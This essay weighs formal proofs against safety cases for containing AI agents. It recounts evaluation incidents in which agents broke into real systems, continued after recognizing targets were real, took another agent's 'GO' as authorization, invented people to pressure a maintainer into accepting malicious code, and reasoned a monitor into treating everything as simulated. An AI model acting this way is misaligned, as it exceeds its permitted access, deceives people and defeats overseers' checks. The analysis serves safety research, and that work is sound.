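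No person authorized the attack. One agent had reasoned that it shouldn't do unauthorized harm to real infrastructure, but when another agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, it accepted that as authorization and carried on. Persuasion played some part, but between AI agents. A containment proof would cover this, since it accounts for any action an agent might take, whatever prompted it.

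### Four breaches through an open connection

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organizations. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident that its first search had missed. A scan of about 481 million transcripts then found no others as serious.

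All four incidents happened in test environments built by one outside firm, Irregular. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither company knew.

- In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It reached a database of real customer or business records and continued after recognizing that the company was real.
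- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. It used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
- An internal research model broke into a company's application but stopped when it realized that the target was real.

Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been sealed as intended, with no connection leaving the test network. Engineers could have proved that the intended design met this rule, but the proof would not have prevented the incidents, because the network in use differed from the design. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

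Nobody authorized these breaches, and they went undetected for months. The office of Rep. Casar of the US House of Representatives complained in a letter that the earliest incident then known went undetected for about three months. The January incident went undetected for about seven months.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. Its researchers then reran parts of the transcripts with altered evidence. Making it clearer to Mythos 5 that the systems were real didn't meaningfully change its behavior until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks its models were reckless and read the evidence in whatever way let them continue.

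The company also tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. A monitor that reviews a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught such behaviour reliably. A program that checks only where a connection goes isn't affected by a model's reasoning. This is an advantage of boundary-enforceable properties that their defenders could emphasise more.

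### An open connection on purpose

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity test that the institute ran 122 times across seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35. No agent broke out of its sandbox, because AISI had given them all internet access so that they could download tools.

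In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no real harm from any of the 19 actions, but it says that in several cases human vigilance narrowly prevented it.

The specification failed first in this case. AISI wanted its agents to download tools, and the rule it chose let them do almost anything online. A gate that allowed downloads from listed sites and blocked everything else would probably have stopped the attempt on the open-source project, and engineers could prove such a gate correct. AISI already used finer network controls in its other evaluations. It says it had judged open access an acceptable risk with earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough. A narrower rule wouldn't help in a test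 that required agents to contribute to real projects, because the gate would have to distinguish honest contributions from malicious ones.

### Sorting the incidents

The answers in this table are an interpretation of the published accounts. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI did not classify their incidents this way.

| What the agents did | Could a proof cover the boundary? | Did the configuration match the designers' assumptions? | What did people do? |
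|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents exchanged messages | Yes, with a rule that separate runs can't affect each other | No, the shared service didn't keep its users apart | Some staff saw the messages, but the runs continued |
| OpenAI's agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face | Yes, if the proof included the package service | Largely, but the service had flaws nobody knew about | Staff let a run continue after an alert in June |
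| Claude models broke into real systems (four incidents) | Yes, with a rule against outside connections | No, the internet was open by mistake | Nobody authorized it or noticed for months |
| AISI's agents targeted real people and projects | Partly, by limiting where agents could post, but not by judging their messages | Yes, the internet was open on purpose | Staff authorized the access, and a maintainer refused the code |

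In every row, the first claim to fail was a residual claim. This supports the critics less than it appears to, because if nobody has proved a boundary, any claim about it that fails will be an unproved one. OpenAI describes its sandbox as tested and validated, and Anthropic relied on a configuration that nobody had checked properly. The incidents can therefore show where a proof might have helped, but not how well proofs work in practice.

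### What each side can claim

Five of the six incidents began with a connection that the organization meant to forbid, and none began with an agent persuading a person to give it access. If each incident counts equally, up to 83 percent began with the kind of failure that proofs address. However, the four Claude incidents share a cause, and counting them as one lowers the figure to two out of three.

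A proof about the sandbox alone, with everything else unchanged, would have prevented none of the six incidents. OpenAI's agents left through a service outside the sandbox, the Claude models used a connection that should have been closed, and AISI's agents had permission to be online. A proof could have prevented five of the six (83 percent) if it had also covered the surrounding services and someone had checked that the proven system was the one in use.

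Engineers can make that last claim much safer to rely on without proving it. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify before every evaluation that the test environment is sealed. OpenAI warns that checking a security guarantee once isn't enough, because several unrelated changes can combine to break it. It recommends having AI agents attack the system continuously to see if the guarantee still holds. Checking the configuration would have caught the open connection in the Claude incidents. It might not have helped OpenAI, which knew about the package service but not what agents could make it do.

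Critics can also trace the causes further back, to badly specified tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that it couldn't succeed without going beyond the task. This makes the incidents look more like failures of specification than the table suggests. As with pilot error, the cause that investigators identify depends partly on how far back they look. But impossible tasks don't explain all the incidents, since some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

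The Hugging Face case is also a rare observation of displacement. OpenAI blocked the known routes to the internet on 5 and 6 July and restarted the tests on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet by 8 July. The agents were looking for a shortcut, not trying to cause harm for its own sake, so this is more displacement than one might expect. Some had trained while the earlier message board and internet access existed, which may have taught them to look for both. Defenders of proofs can fairly reply that OpenAI had repaired particular flaws, whereas a proof would have to exclude every route through the service.

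Evidence is mixed on whether agents turn to persuasion when software stops them. One of OpenAI's agents suggested emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, but another agent rejected the idea as social engineering. AISI's agent did deceive people. Agents in a sealed test have almost nobody to persuade, so these incidents probably understate how often agents would try it inside a company.

Measures that don't provide proof also reduced harmful behavior substantially. OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. In Anthropic's simulation of a task with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. Anyone who would rather spend money on training and monitoring than on proofs can cite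 these results. However, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July experiments. At that scale, some agents could still try to break out even after a hundredfold reduction, and a sound boundary would be needed to contain them.

### How much six incidents can show

All six incidents come from tests in which people had told the models to attack computers and switched off many of their safeguards. Such tests are bound to produce boundary crossings, and Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to behave this way in ordinary use. None of the six involved a malicious user because the choice of cases excluded deliberate misuse, such as the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, in which the agent does what its user wants. None was catastrophic, and a catastrophe might not start the way a small breach does. The list is also incomplete, since other companies disclosed cybersecurity incidents too.

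Most of the evidence comes from the organizations responsible. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI asked the outside researchers to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. METR says that the agreed period began on 26 June, but that it concentrated on those seven days. Its researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could redact their report, although METR says that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions except where it notes otherwise. The review did not cover the incidents during training in May or OpenAI's own investigation, so what is known about the warnings that staff overlooked comes mainly from OpenAI.

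METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, these would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. Anthropic has agreed to an investigation of its four incidents, initially for eight weeks. Investigators will have access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees who may share confidential information. METR's 5 November report on how Anthropic uses AI in its own research is separate from this investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

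## What proofs do to the scrutiny of the remaining claims

About two weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, on-call staff looked into an alert and advised that the test could continue. A warning, like a doubt in a safety case, helps only if people take it seriously enough. Once a proof has settled whether the company's gate can let a forbidden payment through, reviewers can spend their time on the claims about persuasion, misuse and the policy. But the proof may also impress them so much that they examine those claims less carefully and become more confident in the whole safety case than the proof justifies.

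Defenders can add that a proof makes later tests of the same component more informative. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* that a system that has run for *n* hours without failing has only about a 50 percent chance of running for another *n* hours without failing, if nobody knows anything else about it. Showing by tests alone that an aircraft system fails less than once in a billion hours would take about 115,000 years. But engineers who are already 95 percent confident that the system has no critical faults can expect it to run for about another 10*n* hours without a critical failure. A proof can supply some of that confidence for the gate, but not for the agent's emails.

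### How a safety case records its doubts

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) introduced a stricter way of building safety cases. The method requires developers to look for reasons their argument might be wrong and record what they find. They can stop when they are confident that no remaining doubt would change the decision.

A defeater is a specific reason to think that part of the argument is wrong. It may begin as a reviewer's vague worry about a claim, which someone then investigates and makes precise. If the defeater is right, the developer has to change the safety case or the system. If it is wrong, it stays on record with the answer, so that later reviewers can see that someone has already dealt with it. Until someone settles which it is, the claim counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it, up to the top claim.

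The developer can also accept a defeater as a residual doubt. In *Assessing Confidence in Assurance 2.0* (2022), Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a system that tolerates two faults. Its designers have good reason to think two is enough for any expected mission, but a third fault is always possible. They have to consider how likely a third fault is and what it would do, decide whether to accept the risk, and record the decision.

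This decision matters a lot because Bloomfield and Rushby ignore residual doubts when they judge whether an argument is sound. They allow this only if the risk is small enough, and they sort risks into four levels:

- A significant risk is above the threshold for concern, so the developer has to remove or reduce it.
- A minor risk is below the threshold, but many of them together might exceed it. Ten might be acceptable and a hundred might not.
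- A group of minor risks is manageable if their number and combined severity stay below the threshold.
- Risks are negligible if many doubts of the same kind add up to very little, such as a code checker's warnings about programming style.

Only negligible risks and manageable groups of minor risks may remain at the end of a safety case. For an AI agent, much of the dispute between critics and defenders is then about whether doubts about persuasion and misuse fit either category.

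### One doubt about the company's agent

Suppose the company runs a trial to support the subclaim that the agent's words do not manipulate people. The agent tries to get staff to approve fraudulent suppliers, and they refuse every time. A reviewer objects that the staff knew it was a trial. The company repeats the trial without warning them, and the finance manager approves one of the suppliers. The defeater was valid, so the company now requires a second employee to phone each new supplier before the gate will add it to the list.

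The agent might still deceive both employees. Suppose the chance of this is 1 percent a year, and the fraud would go unnoticed for five days. With a proven spending cap of £10,000 a day, the company would lose at most £50,000, so the expected loss is at most £500 a year. If the company's threshold is £5,000 a year, this risk is minor, and the company could accept a few more like it. Without the cap, the agent might take £5 million, and the expected loss would be £50,000 a year, which is significant.

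The proof limits the worst consequence of being wrong about a claim it can't prove, which makes doubt about that claim easier to accept. This works only for money that passes through the gate. The 1 percent is also a guess, and at 10 percent even the capped risk would reach the threshold. Now that the gate is proved, reviewers should spend their time on that guess.

### Confidence that the evidence has not earned

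Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend measuring how much a piece of evidence *E* supports a claim *C*. One of their measures is

log [P(*E* | *C*) / P(*E* | not *C*)].

Evidence has zero weight if it is equally likely whether the claim is true or false. Suppose the claim is that the agent doesn't manipulate anyone, and the evidence is a proof about the gate like Moon and Varshney's. Their proof holds for any AI, so it would succeed just as well if the agent were highly manipulative. A reviewer who was 70 percent confident in the claim before seeing the proof should still be 70 percent confident afterwards. The one good reason to be more confident is that a developer who proves things may also test carefully for manipulation, and a reviewer can check that by asking to see the tests.

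In *The nonsense math effect* (2012), Kimmo Eriksson asked people with postgraduate degrees to judge summaries of research papers. Adding a sentence with a meaningless equation raised the ratings from people trained outside mathematics, science and technology. He found no such effect among people trained in those fields, which is reassuring about engineers who review safety cases. But Barrett and colleagues expect executives, who may have little technical background, to make the final decision to deploy an AI system. An executive who reads that the system's controls are "formally verified" may not ask which controls the proof covers.

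The best-known example of misplaced confidence in a safety case involves an aircraft's flying record rather than a proof. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. But the people who prepared the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, because the type had been flying for over thirty years. That record didn't show that leaking fuel couldn't reach a hot pipe. A proof could mislead reviewers in the same way if it were true and impressive but didn't address the relevant risk, although the Nimrod case doesn't show how often that would happen.

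Safety engineers call a document that merely confirms what its authors already believed "paper safety", and Feakins and colleagues warn that safety cases for frontier AI could do the same. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), which William Greenwell and colleagues based partly on a survey of real safety arguments, also lists assuming the conclusion as an error. Barrett and colleagues describe how an AI developer might make this error by supporting the claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability with a test whose designers had assumed that AI systems lack it.

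Putting a number on confidence doesn't reliably prevent these mistakes. Bloomfield and Rushby report that in 2017 Graydon and Holloway, the NASA researchers who objected to averaging, examined 12 methods for calculating confidence in a safety argument. They changed the inventors' own examples and found that every method could give implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that the methods were meant both to check that an argument is sound and to measure how strong it is. They say that Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples don't affect their own newer method, but they still rely mainly on logic and the search for defeaters.

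*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a simpler method, a proposal to write confidence as *x*|*y*, where *y* is the number of defeaters found and *x* is the number resolved. Suppose reviewers find 50 defeaters, 45 about the gate and five about persuasion. A proof that resolves the 45 gives a score of 45|50, which looks good even if nobody has made progress on persuasion. The score would have been worse if reviewers had divided the same doubts about persuasion into more defeaters.

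Barrett and colleagues had language models act as a panel of experts and estimate the probability that each of eight defeaters in a cyberattack safety case was right. The models gave 69 percent to the concern that serious attacks might stay undisclosed, and 19 percent to the concern that models might scheme to get around the fine-tuning used in tests. Over ten runs, the standard deviation of the estimates for each defeater was only 4 to 7 percentage points. This shows the method is repeatable, but the estimates could still be wrong, because models that shared a blind spot would agree just as closely.

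### What researchers recommend for claims that nobody can prove

Barrett and colleagues recommend giving some people the job of attacking the safety case. The people writing it want to show that their system is safe, so they tend to notice evidence in their favour. Challengers have the opposite bias. They should come first from the team, then from elsewhere in the company and finally from outside. Barrett and colleagues cite a missile defence system whose outside reviewers found a risk of accidental launch, partly because they weren't hoping to confirm that the system was safe. A proof about the gate will be less likely to distract the company's challengers if they have to report separately on each residual claim.

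The company could also make a weaker claim, which it can often support with more confidence. It could claim that the chance of a loss above some amount is below some percentage, rather than that the agent poses no unacceptable risk. Lee and colleagues describe comparison as a way to argue when there is no agreed right answer to test against. For example, the company could compare how often staff approve fraudulent suppliers after emails from the agent and after emails from human assistants. But nobody may ever have checked whether the human assistants were safe enough.

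Feakins and colleagues want developers to look for hazards throughout a system's life, because some risks are easier to reduce early on. For example, a developer could change a model's training to limit what it learns about chemical and biological weapons. The company, similarly, would ask whether the agent needs to email the finance manager at all before measuring how persuasive its emails are. Feakins and colleagues also mention the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's criticism that safety cases distort people's thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risks throughout development.

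None of this works well for dangers that nobody has foreseen. Developers often respond by promising to monitor the system after release, but Barrett and colleagues point out that a monitor may miss something new, which leaves a residual doubt about the monitoring. Assurance 2.0 then requires someone to assess the risk of that doubt, and nobody can assess the risk of a harm they haven't thought of. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more effort into resilience, so that people can recover from harm they didn't expect.

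### What happens when proofs become cheap

Until recently, the strongest practical objection to proofs was the effort they took. In *Prediction* (2025), the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann gives the example of seL4, the operating-system core that protected the helicopter in the HACMS tests. Verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about half a day's work per line of code. At that rate, a gate with 1,000 lines of code would take 500 days of work. This would occupy two safety engineers for more than a year and leave them little time for other work, including the threat modelling that Hatfield-Dodds would rather they did.

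Kleppmann predicts that AI will make proofs much cheaper. A language model can make any number of mistakes while looking for a proof, because the proof checker will reject them. There are some early signs that he is right:

- *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) is a case study by a formal-methods specialist who worked alone with a fleet of AI systems. The author found machine verification not just affordable but essential to working at AI speed, and doesn't claim that other people would get the same result.
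- The software company Galois is working on a project to cut verification from person-years to person-days for the kind of old code that runs critical infrastructure. Galois' *High Voltage* acknowledges that the company still has to show this works at scale.
- *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, a new project that uses AI to help verify the software that runs language models for customers. A flaw there could expose one customer's queries to another when both share a processor.

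If proofs become this easy to produce, the objection about effort becomes much weaker, but people still have to check what the AI has proved. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) tested AI agents on scientific software, using a proof checker called Lean. The agents were good at proving individual steps but unreliable at deciding what to prove. The largest improvement came when human experts specified the intended meaning and the assumptions in advance, which kept the agents from quietly changing the problem, adding false assumptions or proving a weaker theorem.

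*AutoAssumption* (2026) uses AI and Lean to search for better algorithms for machine-learning systems, but a person still has to confirm that the problem statement matches what experts in the field mean. The AI also chooses how to divide an algorithm into assumptions, and a second run might produce a different list. Reviewers who rely on one list to decide what still needs checking could miss an assumption that another run would have made explicit.

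Kleppmann expects specifications to become the main difficulty, but he still calls this progress because writing a specification is far quicker than writing a proof by hand. He also thinks the risk of AI making errors when it translates ordinary language into formal language is manageable, though the error rates in the earlier planning benchmark make that look optimistic.

The number of specifications is another problem. When a proof took years, experts had plenty of time to argue about what it should prove. In ARIA's revised thesis, Ammann (2026) writes that AI agents can now produce more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months. If AI verified 200 components a week and the available experts could properly review only 20 specifications, nine-tenths of the specifications would not be properly reviewed, even though ARIA expects trust to be concentrated in them. Faster proofs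 could therefore free reviewers' time but also increase the number of systems that look safer than they are.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda by security specialists, ranks the formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. It says that proofs can't remove every risk but can greatly reduce the ways an AI agent could exploit a system. It also predicts that AI coding agents will make proofs practical for many more components, which could be a reason to rank verification higher.

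### Comparing reviews with and without a proof

An experiment could show whether proofs free reviewers to scrutinize the remaining claims or mislead them into trusting those claims. Researchers would write two versions of a safety case for the company's agent, identical except that one would support the claim about the gate with tests alone and the other would add a proof. Both would contain the same flaws, planted in the claims about persuasion, misuse and the policy. The researchers would give each reviewer one version at random and count how many of the flaws the reviewer found.

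The researchers would need to run the comparison in two ways. Some reviewers would have ten hours for the whole safety case, so a proof could save them time on the gate. The others would have to spend exactly five hours on the residual claims, so a proof couldn't give them any extra time there. The results might look like this, with invented figures:

| Time allowed | Flaws found without the proof | Flaws found with the proof |
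|---|---|---|
| Ten hours for the whole safety case | 40% | 55% |
| Five hours for the residual claims | 42% | 36% |

In this example, the proof makes reviewers less careful in the same amount of time, but the extra time more than makes up for it. Defenders would be right about the overall effect, even though the proof creates some false confidence, as critics say. If reviewers with the proof also found fewer flaws in the ten-hour version, the proof would be making the review worse. It might still be worth having for the failures it prevents, but the developer would need to weigh the missed flaws against those failures.

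With one planted flaw in each safety case, researchers would need about 170 reviewers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 40 to 55 percent. Detecting the smaller fall from 42 to 36 percent would take about 1,000 in each group. Planting several flaws in each case would reduce the number needed, which matters because qualified reviewers are scarce.

The researchers should also ask each reviewer how confident they are in every residual claim, since a proof about the gate should leave those answers almost unchanged. Finally, they should give executives a one-page summary of each version and ask whether they would approve the agent, because an executive may never see the list of doubts the reviewers worked from.
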